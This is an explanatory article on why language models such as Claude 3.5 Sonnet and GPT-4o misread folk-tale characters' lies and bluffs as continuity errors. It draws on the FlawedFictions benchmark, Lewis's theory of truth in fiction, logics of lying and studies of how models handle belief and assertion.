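# Why language models misread a character's bluff as a factual inconsistency

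## A bluff that a language model reported as a story error

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can check a story for continuity errors, which are statements that contradict what the rest of the story makes true. For example, a character with blonde hair might have black hair a few scenes later without explanation. Finding these errors helps writers, and researchers use the task to measure how well a model follows what it reads. But characters also say false things on purpose. Because a lie contradicts the rest of the story in much the same way as a continuity error, a language model may report it as the author's mistake.

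The clearest published example involves a Norwegian folk tale, Asbjørnsen and Moe's *The Cat on the Dovrefell*. A man from Finnmark has caught a great white bear and is taking it to the king of Denmark. On Christmas Eve he asks for lodging at Halvor's cottage. Halvor refuses at first, because a pack of trolls drives his family out every Christmas Eve, but the traveller persuades him. The family lay the tables for the trolls and leave, while the traveller takes the side-room and the bear lies under the stove. When the trolls come, a small one mistakes the bear for a cat and offers it a piece of sausage on a fork. The bear gets up and chases the whole pack out of the house.

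A year later Halvor is cutting wood when a troll calls from the forest to ask whether he still has his big cat. Halvor says she is at home under the stove and now has seven kittens, "far bigger and fiercer than she is herself". The troll shouts back that the trolls will never come again, and they never do.

Halvor has no cat. The bear belonged to a stranger who was taking it to Denmark, and nothing in the tale suggests that it came back. The troll can't know this. Halvor's answer is a lie, meaning a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants the hearer to believe. It is also a bluff, meaning a pretence of strength or resources intended to change what an opponent does. Halvor is bluffing so that he can have his Christmas dinner in peace.

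To get the joke, a reader needs theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and to use those attributions in reasoning. The reader has to see that Halvor has noticed what the troll thinks. The troll's question shows that he believes the "cat" was Halvor's, and Halvor bases his bluff on that belief. Psychologists call a belief about someone else's belief a second-order belief.

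Other versions of the tale support this reading. Ashliman (2000), in *The Bear Trainer and His Cat*, collects nine tales of the same type, from Scotland to Moravia, and in six of them somebody tells the monster that the "cat" now has young. Some versions make the motive explicit. In one from Germany, the farmer grasps the situation "with ready wit". In another, a miller fears that a water spirit means to resume its visits, so he quickly answers that the cat has ninety-nine young. The Dovrefell version gives only Halvor's answer and the troll's retreat, so the reader has to infer the motive.

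### What the model reported

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a lightly altered copy of the tale and asked whether it contained a continuity error. A second call to the same model, the verifier, checked each error the first call proposed.

The model's answer contained a potential error in the story, concerning who owned the house and the bear. According to the answer, the house must be Halvor's because the man with the bear asks him for lodging in the first year. In the second year, however, Halvor speaks of the bear as if it were his own pet, although it belonged to a traveller who was taking it to the king of Denmark. The answer also included the claim that the story leaves out how Halvor came to own the bear and what happened to its first owner.

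The model had the facts right until the last step. It had found a real mismatch, a clash between something a character says or does and something the story has established. A mismatch alone does not show who is responsible for it, and the model attributed this one to the author when Halvor was responsible. Its complaint that the tale never explains how Halvor got the bear makes sense only if he did get it, so the model had in effect treated his claim as true. Its answer does not mention the kittens, though seven cubs under a year old, each bigger than a full-grown bear, should make anyone suspicious.

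According to Ahuja and colleagues, the model made the mistake because it failed to recognize that Halvor is bluffing. The trolls do not know that the bear belonged to the other man, and Halvor takes advantage of this.

### The error that was really there

This copy of the tale did contain a continuity error, but the model missed it. Ahuja and colleagues had planted the error while building FlawedFictions, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with known answers) for finding plot holes. They added new errors to old stories instead of using famous plot holes, because a model may have seen discussions of those in its training data and could answer from memory.

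Their method takes a fact from a story's opening and contradicts it in the later parts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, splits the story into three acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes. It then scores each fact from 1 to 4 for how much the later acts depend on it. The method uses only facts scored 2 or 3, since changing a 1 leaves the story as it was and changing a 4 ruins it. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4-turbo, rewrites the whole story as though the chosen fact were false. Finally, the program joins the original first act, where the fact is true, to the rewritten second and third acts, which assume it is false.

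In the published translation of Halvor's tale, from Asbjørnsen and Moe, the trolls "ate and drank, and tasted everything". In the benchmark's copy they look around puzzled, "not finding their usual feast", and the small troll has to take a sausage from his own stash, even though the family have just laid the tables with porridge, fish and sausages. This contradiction is the planted error. The conversation between Halvor and the troll has the same words in both texts, so the bluff comes from the folk tale, not from the editing.

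A spliced story does not always contradict itself, because the rewritten acts may fit the old opening. Ahuja and colleagues therefore filtered the stories twice. They first kept a story only if GPT-4o, shown the text with the altered lines marked, found an error in at least four of five attempts. At least three paid annotators then judged each proposed error, and the story stayed in only if most of them agreed that the error was genuine. Of the roughly 300 stories that reached the annotators, 207 passed. Adding 207 unaltered originals gave a benchmark of 414 fairy tales, myths, legends and some historical fiction, averaging about 730 words each.

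The benchmark has two tasks. In classification, the model labels the story as having a continuity error or not. In localisation, it must also identify the sentences that introduce the error and the earlier sentences they contradict. It gets credit if each of its two sets includes at least one correct sentence.

On a yes-or-no score the Halvor answer counts as correct, because the story has an error and the model reported one. Only localisation exposes the mistake, because the sentences the model cited, about the bear's owner, don't overlap with those about the missing feast. An accuracy figure for a story checker can therefore count some misread bluffs as correct answers. Had the model given the same answer about the unaltered tale, which has no error, the answer would have been a false alarm and lowered the score. The system that made this mistake, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the verifier, had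 the best localisation score of any system in the study, level with the human readers.

### A merchant who breaks his promise

GPT-4o made a similar mistake in an Indian tale with no planted error. A poor woman finds a small, shining white bead inside a fish and takes it to a Bunniah (merchant), who offers her as much ghee, food and oil as she can carry, that day and for many days to come. She hands over the bead, not knowing it is a valuable pearl, and goes home laden with good things. The merchant chuckles, and the narrator adds that he was crafty and never kept his promise.

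GPT-4o reported a contradiction in the merchant's character. Its explanation was that he is at first willing to provide food and supplies but later turns out to have broken his word. Ahuja and colleagues answer that people can lie for material gain, and that the greedy Bunniah is a common stereotype in old texts. The merchant misstates his own intention. Unlike Halvor's lie, his is not a bluff, because he makes no show of strength and has no opponent to scare off.

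The model had some reason to report the bluff as an error. Ahuja and colleagues count out-of-character behaviour as a continuity error because it contradicts traits that the story has established, and their benchmark includes real cases. One story about King Arthur's court opens by praising Sir Launcelot as courteous and the first to rejoice in another knight's renown. A line planted near the end makes him aloof and intent on personal glory, which is an error that a model should report. The merchant seems to change in the same way, from generous to mean. The difference is that the narrator vouches for Launcelot's courtesy, while the only evidence of the merchant's generosity is his own offer.

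People often explain mistakes like these by saying that language models cannot represent a character's private knowledge. That fits Halvor's case well, since his trick depends on something the troll does not know. It fits the pearl case less well, because GPT-4o did not have to work out anybody's secret. The narrator says outright that the woman did not know what she had, calls the merchant crafty and reports the broken promise.

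Two other explanations cover both cases. The models may be able to work out who knows what but fail to do so when asked about errors rather than beliefs. Or they may be too ready to report errors. The stated goal in the study's default prompt is to identify any continuity errors. The prompt includes advice to note contradictions between earlier and later parts of the story, but no mention that characters sometimes lie. A model with those instructions might report the first clash it finds.

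Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet a follow-up question about whether Halvor really had the bear at home would have helped to distinguish the three explanations. A correct answer would have been strong evidence against plain inability. The published cases include no such question, so they fit all three to some degree, and choosing between them requires other experiments.

### Four kinds of mistake, and how much they prove

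Ahuja and colleagues sorted the mistakes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the latter with and without the verifier, into four categories. Halvor and the merchant illustrate one of these, the misreading of a character's motives or behaviour. The researchers note that a character who is "deceptively nice or bluffing" does not necessarily create a continuity error.

The remaining categories have no obvious connection with deception:

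- Losing track of the state of people and things. GPT-4o read about a widow who had lost her husband and seven sons and who lived with a daughter and a young son. It then objected that the young son was alive at the end.
- Missing the conventions of a genre. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complained that a dead dog comes back to speak in court although the story has established nothing supernatural. The dog had been talking since early in the tale.
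- Reading too much into a rule. The birds tell Turkey Buzzard to try on no suit of feathers more than once, and he tries on several suits, once each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a broken promise.

These categories overlap. In a ghost story, a schoolteacher named Palmer agrees to meet two friends at eight o'clock and walk with them to a haunted house. He does not turn up, and his tracks in the snow later show that he went straight to the house from his lodging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the verifier called this an error, on the grounds that a man who intended to meet his friends would have gone to them first. Ahuja and colleagues classify this mistake as losing track of states. But the model had the tracks right, and its mistake was to assume that a man who agrees to a plan will carry it out, much like assuming that a merchant who makes an offer will honour it. Even a careful count by category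 would therefore leave some doubt about how many of the mistakes concern motives.

Human readers seldom made these mistakes. Ahuja and colleagues recruited nine undergraduates with English majors and collected three responses to each of 50 stories. The students' mistakes usually came from overlooking a detail, which the researchers attributed to limited working memory. The comparison is slightly uneven because the students had a study guide with definitions and worked examples. In one example, a suitor passes off a fake jewelled branch as a treasure from a distant mountain. The guide marks the unexplained appearance of some siblings as an error but doesn't comment on the fake branch. An attentive student could learn from this that a character's deceit is not a story error. English students probably didn't need this hint, but the default prompt for the models contains no examples at all.

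The study does not show how often models misread a deception, because its analysis of mistakes is qualitative and gives no count for any category. The appendix prints eight distinct cases, two of which depend on a lie, but all eight are illustrations, so that ratio can't be used to estimate a rate. FlawedFictions was not designed to test deception. It includes liars because old folk tales are full of them, and it has no label for the stories in which they appear, so there is no way to tell how many lies the models read correctly.

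GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and the newest models in the benchmark date from early 2025. Later models may well read Halvor's answer correctly.

The underlying confusion may have lasted longer, at least among the people who write the instructions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, built an automatic checker for long stories written by language models. The prompt for its judging model includes a sample error in which a character says "I've never seen this woman", although a line three chapters earlier mentions time he and Sarah spent together. The sample is labelled a contradiction of memory. In a detective novel, the same contradiction would suggest that he is lying, but the prompt has no instruction to consider that possibility.

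A badly chosen sample is not a documented misreading. The checker also did well on a test with planted errors of characterisation, where 121 of its 126 reports were right. How far that result extends to bluffs depends on whether the test stories included characters who lie.

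## What a reader must work out to recognise a bluff

Halvor's answer to the troll contradicts nothing in his story, although it looks as if it does. To show this, we need an exact definition of a continuity error.

### The definition

Ahuja and colleagues treat a story, f, as a set of propositions, F. A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, and every proposition in F is true in the story world. One of them, e, is a continuity error if the others together imply that e is false:

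> isTrue(f, F − {e}) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬e)

Here F − {e} is the set F without e, and ¬e means "not e". To test a statement, a checker sets it aside and checks whether the rest of the story implies that it is false.

If a character has blonde hair in one sentence and black hair in another, each sentence rules out the other, so both meet the definition. A reader can't tell from logic alone which one the author got wrong.

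Even this example depends on knowledge from outside the text, since stories don't state that blonde hair isn't black. Ahuja and colleagues give a better-known case from the film *Citizen Kane*. Kane dies alone, and reporters then try to find out what his last word meant. The film contradicts itself only for a viewer who assumes that nobody hears the last words of a man who dies alone. A second version of the definition therefore includes the reader's background beliefs.

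Only some of a reader's beliefs about the world carry over to a story. Most readers believe that trolls don't exist, for example, but that belief shouldn't count against a tale about trolls. Ahuja and colleagues decide which beliefs carry over by using the philosopher David Lewis's theory from *Truth in fiction* (1978). Lewis imagines worlds in which somebody tells the story as known fact. A statement is true in the story if it holds in the worlds of this kind that differ least from our own, or from the world as the story's original community believed it to be.

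For example, Sherlock Holmes lived closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo Station. Conan Doyle never wrote this, but a world where Holmes is real and London's geography is unchanged is closer to what readers believe than one where the stations are in different places.

Ahuja and colleagues write this as an operation, TF, which picks out the background beliefs that survive in a given story:

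> TF(F) = all b in B for which distance(W[F, b], W) < distance(W[F, ¬b], W)

W is the world as the reader believes it to be, and B is everything true in it. W[F, b] is the closest world to W in which the story's propositions and b both hold. A belief carries over if keeping it takes the reader less far from W than giving it up. (The published formula has "similarity" in place of distance, but the inequality works only if a smaller number means a closer world.) The extended definition adds these beliefs to the premises:

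> isTrue(f, F − {e}) ∧ isTrue(f, TF(F − {e})) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬e)

The error that Ahuja and colleagues planted in Halvor's tale meets this definition. Let e be the statement that the trolls do not find their usual feast. In the rest of the story, the family lays out the food and the trolls come down "when everything was left as usual". Readers also believe that anyone who walks into a room full of food will find it. Together these imply that the trolls find their feast, which contradicts e. The narrator states both e and the events that contradict it, so the contradiction can't be attributed to a character.

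Both versions of the definition start from F, a finished list of what is true in the story. Compiling that list is a separate problem, and the misreading of Halvor's answer begins at that step.

### Working through Halvor's answer

Let p be the proposition that Halvor's big cat is at home under the stove with seven kittens. The narrator never asserts p, only that Halvor says it. What enters the story world is therefore "Halvor says p". The relevant propositions are these:

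1. The bear belonged to a traveller who was taking it to the king of Denmark. (The narrator reports this.)
2. A traveller who is taking an animal to a king keeps it with him when he moves on. (This is a background belief.)
3. The bear is therefore no longer at Halvor's house, and p is false. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
4. A year later, Halvor says p. (The narrator reports this.)

Propositions 3 and 4 are compatible, because people can say things that are false. To get a contradiction, a reader has to add a rule:

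5. Whatever a character says is true.

Together, 4 and 5 imply p, while 3 implies not-p. Without the rule, p is no longer part of the story world, so the contradiction disappears.

The rule can't be a background belief either. TF includes only what the reader believes to be true of the world, and no adult reader believes that people never lie. Readers do believe that people usually mean what they say, which makes p more likely when Halvor says it but doesn't imply p.

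*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011), a paper on the logic of lying, describes the film *The Invention of Lying*, whose characters do accept the rule. In the film, nobody has yet thought of saying anything untrue. The hero, who has $300 in his account, tells a bank clerk that he has $800. Her screen shows $300, so she concludes that the bank's data must be wrong, apologises and pays him the $800. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's report on Halvor followed the same logic, treating the character's word as true and the record as wrong.

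Ignoring everything characters say would be no better. Early in the tale, Halvor tells the traveller that a pack of trolls comes every Christmas Eve, and until they arrive, his word is the only evidence that they exist. A reader who dismissed it would not know why the family was leaving home. Halvor tells the truth the first year but lies the second, so the reader has to judge each statement separately.

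The words "said Halvor" mark where his claims begin and end, but some stories have no such markers. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, discusses a song narrated by Ugly Dave, an old one-eyed stockman who boasts of his riding, branding and shearing and finally declares himself "duke of every blasted thing". No other narrator corrects him. Lewis concludes that in this fiction a stockman tells a boastful pack of lies. Dave is duke of everything only in a second fiction, the one he tells about himself. Halvor's seven kittens likewise exist only in the story he tells the troll.

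Lewis thought people can intuitively tell the two fictions apart, but he had no analysis of how. A singer who pretends to be Dave pretending to tell the truth does much the same as a singer who pretends to be Dave really telling it. Lewis writes that treating them as the same, which would make Dave the duke of everything, "would be to miss the point entirely".

### Who knows what about the bear

Halvor is lying only if he believes p is false, so a reader who knows that p is false must still work out what he believes. His lie works only because the trolls know less than he does.

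| About the bear | The reader | Halvor | The trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Knows it is a bear | Knows it is a bear | Think it is a cat |
| Whose it was | Knows it was the traveller's | Knows it was the traveller's | Think it was Halvor's |
| What it did on Christmas Eve | Knows it chased the trolls out | Was away, but seems to have found out | Know it chased them out |
| Where it is a year later | Can infer that it has gone | Knows whether it is in his house | Don't know, so one of them asks |

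Readers have to infer that Halvor knows about the chase. He had left the house before the trolls arrived, and the tale never mentions anyone telling him what happened. But he understands at once which "cat" the troll means, and he says it is under the stove, where the bear had been lying. Readers assume that he heard the story from the traveller or worked it out, and they don't complain that the author left this out.

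With the table in place, Halvor's aim takes one line:

> Halvor believes ¬p, and Halvor intends that the trolls believe p.

The second half is a second-order attitude, an intention about what somebody else believes. Choosing the right p also takes a second-order belief, in this case Halvor's belief that the trolls think the cat is his. If the trolls had known the bear belonged to a passing stranger, the same answer would have been useless.

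Lying depends on what the speaker believes, so a lie can be true by accident. If the traveller had come back with the bear and seven enormous cubs while Halvor was out cutting wood, Halvor's answer would have been correct, but he would still have been lying. A reader who compared his words only with the facts would miss the lie.

### Four explanations of a mismatch

A reader who notices that Halvor's claim doesn't fit the rest of the tale can explain the mismatch in four ways.

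The author may have made a mistake. Conan Doyle put Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another, without explanation. This is a problem for Lewis's theory because no possible world matches a story that contradicts itself, so strictly speaking everything is true in such a story. In his postscripts, Lewis divides the story into consistent fragments and counts a statement as true if it is true in at least one of them. It is then true that Watson had a shoulder wound and true that he had a leg wound, but not that he had both. Badura and Berto (2018), in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, instead add impossible worlds, in which contradictions can hold. Lewis's theory needs a change like these to handle the missing feast, but not to handle Halvor's bluff. Halvor is bluffing a year later whether or not the trolls find their food.

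The character may be lying. This requires a motive, and Halvor has an obvious one.

The character may be mistaken. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes concludes that a Russell's viper reached its victim by climbing a rope, which that snake can't do. *Truth in Fiction*, a blog post by Futility Closet (2014), quotes Lewis's explanation that "the story never quite says that Holmes was right". Perhaps Holmes was wrong and the snake took another route. Van Ditmarsch calls such a statement truthful but false, because the speaker believes it. This explanation is weak for Halvor, since he would have to be wrong about a bear under his own stove.

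Finally, something may have happened that the text doesn't report. A year passes between the chase and the conversation in the wood. The traveller might have sold Halvor the bear, or come back through the Dovrefell and left it with him. Proposition 2 in the derivation is only usually true, so the story never strictly rules this out. If Halvor did acquire the bear, there is no contradiction even for a reader who believes every word he says. The model's report therefore depended on assuming both that Halvor was telling the truth and that he had no way of getting the bear. The lack of an explanation for how he got it, which the model flagged, is at most a loose end. Ahuja and colleagues list unresolved storylines as a different kind of plot hole from continuity errors.

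But a reader determined to defend an author could invent an unreported event to excuse almost any error, so some limit is necessary. Lewis's comparison of worlds was meant for background facts such as the map of London, but it suggests a reasonable limit here, which is that readers should prefer the explanation that departs least from what they believe about people and things. A farmer lying to keep trolls away from his dinner departs very little from those beliefs, whereas a traveller giving up a present meant for a king and a bear's seven cubs outgrowing her within a year depart much further. An unreported event at the trolls' feast would have to be stranger still, because the tables are full as the trolls come in and nobody has time to clear them.

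The Indian merchant's broken promise fits two of the explanations, neither of which involves a mistake by the author. Most likely he lied about his intentions, but he might have meant the offer and changed his mind on the way home, which the narrator doesn't report.

### Earlier attempts to formalise deception

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models existed. In *Interacting plans*, Bruce and Newman (1978) developed a notation for situations in which two people's plans affect each other, and used it to analyse a small part of *Hansel and Gretel*, a tale full of deceptions. In *Analysis of Interacting Plans as a Guide to the Understanding of Story Structure*, Bruce (1979) then applied the method to a children's story about a fox and a rooster.

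The fox finds the rooster in a treetop and invites him home for breakfast, intending to eat him. The rooster accepts, provided that his friend, who is asleep in the hollow trunk, can come too. The fox expects a second rooster and puts his head into the hollow. The friend is a dog, who bites him on the nose.

Bruce gives each character a "belief space", which holds that character's picture of the situation, including what he thinks the other believes. The fox's plan to eat the rooster belongs in the fox's space, and also in the rooster's, as something the rooster believes about the fox. But the rooster thinks the fox believes the plan is still secret, so it must stay out of the space three levels down, which holds what the rooster thinks the fox thinks the rooster believes. Bruce calls the breakfast a virtual plan, one that a character wants somebody else to believe in but doesn't intend to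 carry out.

The method handles both stories that the models misread. In one, the merchant's promise of food for many days is a virtual plan. In the other, Halvor's space contains his beliefs that the bear has gone and that the trolls think he owns it.

Bruce also found that how a reader interprets the whole story can depend on a single "critical belief". Many readers, especially young ones, thought the rooster had survived by luck, and one ten-year-old explained that roosters are dumb animals with pointed heads. These readers had missed that the rooster knows foxes eat roosters. Without that belief, his elaborate trick looks like a polite reply to an invitation. In Halvor's tale, the critical belief is that Halvor knows the bear has gone. A reader who misses it will think he is just answering a question about his cat, and may well wonder where he got the cat.

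Bruce acknowledged that the notation becomes hard to follow with three or more characters, and that if beliefs change during the story, the analyst needs a new set of diagrams for each point in time. He also acknowledged that each diagram represents only one interpretation, so the notation can show how a clever rooster differs from a lucky one, but not which of them is in the story.

Van Ditmarsch's logic is better at handling change. It represents beliefs as a set of possible situations, with links showing which ones each character considers possible. Before Halvor answers, the troll considers it possible that the big cat is still at Halvor's house and possible that it is not. Halvor considers only the situation without the cat possible. His lie changes the links so that the troll considers only the situation with the cat possible, while Halvor's own beliefs stay the same. The logic can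 also model lies about what other people believe.

Van Ditmarsch's logic classifies speakers by what they believe. Someone who says p is truthful if she believes p, lying if she believes p is false, and bluffing if she is unsure whether p is true. By these definitions, Halvor is lying rather than bluffing.

He also distinguishes three kinds of hearer. One believes whatever he hears, even if his beliefs then contradict each other. Another accepts only what fits his existing beliefs, and a third accepts everything but gives up any old belief that conflicts with it. All three would believe Halvor's story if, like the troll, they had no reason to think that the cat had gone. A reader does have a reason, so the differences matter for a reader. A story checker that adds every character's claims to its list of facts resembles the hearer who believes everything. Its list then places the bear both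 gone and under the stove, and it reports the contradiction as the author's mistake.

Van Ditmarsch mentions the speaker's intention to deceive in his definition of a lie but does not model it. His logic can therefore predict what the troll will believe after Halvor's answer, but not explain why Halvor wants him to believe it. It also covers lies about facts and beliefs but not lies about planned actions, so it does not cover the merchant's false promise.

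In his 2022 thesis, *Identifying plot holes in narrative stories by simulating events*, Aron Davids set out to find authors' mistakes, which neither Bruce nor van Ditmarsch was trying to do. According to Ahuja and colleagues, he used epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, to detect plot holes. They took one of their examples from him, the team of police officers in *The Dark Knight Rises* who spend months trapped underground and come out clean-shaven. His approach requires a story in the form of structured events, so it can't process ordinary prose directly.

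Before a logic-based system can run, somebody has to turn the prose into events. This step matters a great deal for bluffs, because that person must choose between writing "the cat is at home" and "Halvor says the cat is at home". Once they choose correctly, the formal part is fairly easy. Language models have a great advantage over these systems because they can read the prose directly, but an instruction to look for contradictions doesn't force them to keep the two statements apart.

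### The steps of a correct reading

Recognising Halvor's bluff takes four steps, which readers can take in any order. Some will probably become suspicious at the seven giant kittens and only then think back to who owned the bear. But a reader who skips a step can easily end up with the wrong explanation.

1. Separate speech from fact. Halvor says that the cat is at home, and the story world contains his saying it. Whether the cat is there remains an open question.
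2. Track knowledge. Halvor knows whose bear it was and whether it is in his house. The trolls know neither, and the troll's question shows Halvor what they wrongly believe.
3. Infer a motive. Halvor gains a peaceful Christmas if the trolls believe him, so he has a reason to say something he knows is false.
4. Judge the mismatch. Compare the lie with an honest mistake, an unreported event and a slip by the author, and report a continuity error only if the slip is the most likely of the four.

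## Keeping a character's words apart from the facts of the story

The simplest way to look for contradictions in a story is to compare its sentences two at a time. Ahuja and colleagues used a checker that does this as a baseline for the language models. It processes each sentence without its context, so it cannot separate what a character says from what is true in the story, which is the first step in a correct reading.

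### Comparing sentences in pairs

The baseline uses an entailment model, a program trained to classify how two sentences relate. Given "The man is asleep" and "The man is running", it estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Ahuja and colleagues used DeBERTa-v3-large, which is far smaller than a chatbot, and trained it on a standard collection of sentence pairs. It classified 91% of the collection's test pairs correctly. The baseline runs this model on every ordered pair of sentences in a story. If the model labels no pair contradictory, the baseline reports no error. Otherwise it reports the contradictory pair with the highest confidence score.

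The checker flagged every flawed story in FlawedFictions, so its recall, the share of real errors it reported, was 1.00. But it also flagged nearly all the sound stories. Its precision, the share of its reports that were right, was 0.52 in a benchmark where half the stories have an error. When it also had to identify the contradictory sentences, it scored 0.04, while a checker that always answers "no error" would score 0.50.

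The baseline's score of 0.04 overstates its ability to find errors. It located the planted error in about 2% of the flawed stories, or roughly four out of 207, and got most of its credit from the dozen or so sound stories in which it flagged no error.

The number of comparisons goes a long way to explain the perfect recall. A story of 40 sentences has 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs. Suppose the entailment model wrongly sees a contradiction in only one pair in 500, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that a sound story gets through without a false alarm is then

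> (1 − 1/500)^1560 ≈ 0.04

A checker like that flags almost everything, so it can hardly miss a flawed story. The baseline did worse on longer stories, with a localisation score of 0.00 on a second set of stories between 1,200 and 4,000 words long.

Many of these false alarms do not involve lying. For example, a door can be shut in one sentence and open in another because somebody opened it. Lies are a special problem because a better entailment model would not solve it. Suppose a story contains the sentence "Anna put the letter in the drawer" and later "'I never touched the letter,' said Anna." The story is consistent if Anna is lying, but it has an error if the author forgot about the drawer. The two sentences are identical in both cases, so a method that compares only two sentences at a time cannot tell which case it is. It would also need the parts of the story that show whether Anna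 has something to hide and what her listener already knows.

Such a checker needs a fixed policy on quoted speech, and both obvious policies fail. Treating everything a character says as true made Halvor's bluff look like a contradiction. Ignoring everything inside quotation marks would make the checker miss every real error in dialogue.

The baseline might well have missed Halvor's answer, because a reader has to infer from several passages that he has no cat, and no single pair of sentences contains them all. A language model reads the whole story, so it can find the mismatch. It then has to recognise that one side of the mismatch is only something Halvor said.

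### Saying something without asserting it

To recognise this, a model has to consider what a speaker is doing with a sentence as well as what the sentence means. A puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942 gives a way to test whether it does. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the speaker claims a belief in the first half and denies it in the second. The absurdity comes from the act of asserting, so someone who reads the first half aloud from a sheet of paper can add the second half without absurdity.

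In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the first test of Moore's paradox on language models. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. They took 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and made three sentences from each by adding "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" or "but it isn't". They asked the models to imagine that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and to judge whether it made sense.

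Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentence most often, Moore's sentence less often, and the flat contradiction least often. People rank the three in the same order. Rewording Moore's sentence or inserting material between its halves generally did not make the models accept it more often, so they were not simply rejecting a memorised string of words.

The researchers then kept the sentence and changed the situation. A teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. The sentence on Robin's worksheet is "The side gate is closed." She says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Now her remark makes sense, because she is reading the first half aloud and asserting only the second.

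A classroom setting might make a model more lenient about everything, so the test had two controls. One was the harmless sentence, and the other was "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is not on the worksheet and so stays absurd. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often the models accepted each sentence when Robin was in the classroom.

| Sentence | Models reasoning first | Models answering at once |
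|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Harmless sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Moore's sentence about her turn, not read aloud | −4 | +10 |

Most of the gain comes from the sentence Robin reads. So with a line or two of context, most of these models can tell that a speaker's words do not express what she believes. This ability is much of what the first step requires, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models take all speech at face value.

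How they reach the judgement is another matter. Zheng and colleagues compared the models with the Rational Speech Act framework, a theory of conversation in which a listener interprets a remark by imagining what a speaker would say in each possible situation:

> L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

Here u is the remark and s is a possible state of the speaker, including her evidence, her belief and what she is doing. S(u | s) is the probability that a speaker in state s would say u, and P(s) is how likely that state was before the remark. L(s | u) is the probability the listener gives to s after hearing u. If a speaker in some state would never say u, S(u | s) is zero and the listener should rule that state out, however likely it seemed beforehand.

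The researchers measured each model's speaker and listener separately. They described 12 states that Robin might be in, based on the models' own suggestions about why she might say such things. They then asked each model how likely she was to say each of four sentences in each state. In a separate prompt, they gave the model a sentence and asked how likely each state was.

The models' answers as speakers did not match their answers as listeners. In one state, Robin has checked something and found it to be so, but a feeling keeps her from believing it, as when someone has seen the safety inspections for a glass walkway and still expects the floor to give way. Most of the models ruled out Moore's sentence for a speaker in this state and expected her to say that the walkway is not safe. But when given Moore's sentence and asked who might have said it, many of the same models accepted her. When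 the models reasoned first, they accepted as listeners between 27% and 58% of the states they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. Only four of 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting gave matching answers in both roles for every state.

The researchers sorted 1,741 reasoning traces, the text the models wrote while reasoning, by the steps they contained. When Robin spoke without any context, the models rejected her sentence in 70% of the traces by naming Moore's paradox or stating the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. When she was reading aloud, they reinterpreted the first half of the sentence in most traces as a report of what was written. No trace contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could properly assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recognise which sentences are odd, but don't work this out from what an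 assertion demands of the speaker. Because a trace may not reflect the computation behind an answer, the researchers treat the traces as further behaviour to explain.

A rule about sincere assertion works poorly for characters who lie. A reader who applies it to Halvor without asking whether he is sincere will conclude that he believes his cat is at home under the stove, and the tale will then seem inconsistent about the bear. A listener who followed the formula would consider the possibility that Halvor knows the bear has gone and wants the trolls to stay away. A man in that position is quite likely to say what Halvor says, so S(u | s) is high and the lie is easy to recognise.

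This is an extrapolation, because none of the 12 states gives Robin a reason to deceive anyone. In the closest one, she teases a worried friend by pretending to doubt something. The open-weight models are also fairly small, with at most 36 billion parameters, and larger models may connect speaker and listener better.

### Belief, knowledge and fact

Robin's disbelief is easy to see because she announces it. Models have more trouble with a belief that conflicts with something they have learned. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces KaBLE, a benchmark of 13 tasks that test whether a model can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. In one task, a speaker expresses a false belief and the model has to confirm that the speaker holds it. If a man says he believes that the sun goes round the earth and then asks whether he believes it, the right answer is yes, even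 though the belief is false.

Across 15 models, accuracy on false beliefs averaged 54.4% when the speaker used the first person and 80.7% when the belief belonged to a third person. The final version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. When a first-person belief was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and that of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

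The most recent models in the study were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*. This knowledge seems to have interfered when they were asked what somebody else believed.

In its mistake about Halvor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated a character's claim as a fact. The mistake in KaBLE is the opposite, because models let the facts override a person's belief. In both cases, the model gives one answer when it needs two, one about the world and one about the person.

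The third-person figure is more relevant to stories, because characters are third persons. It is also much more encouraging, but about one answer in five was still wrong, even though the question states the belief and the models don't have to infer it. The speakers in KaBLE are sincere, so the benchmark doesn't show how models interpret someone who says one thing and believes another. It also covers only models from 2025 and earlier.

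### Narrators who get things wrong

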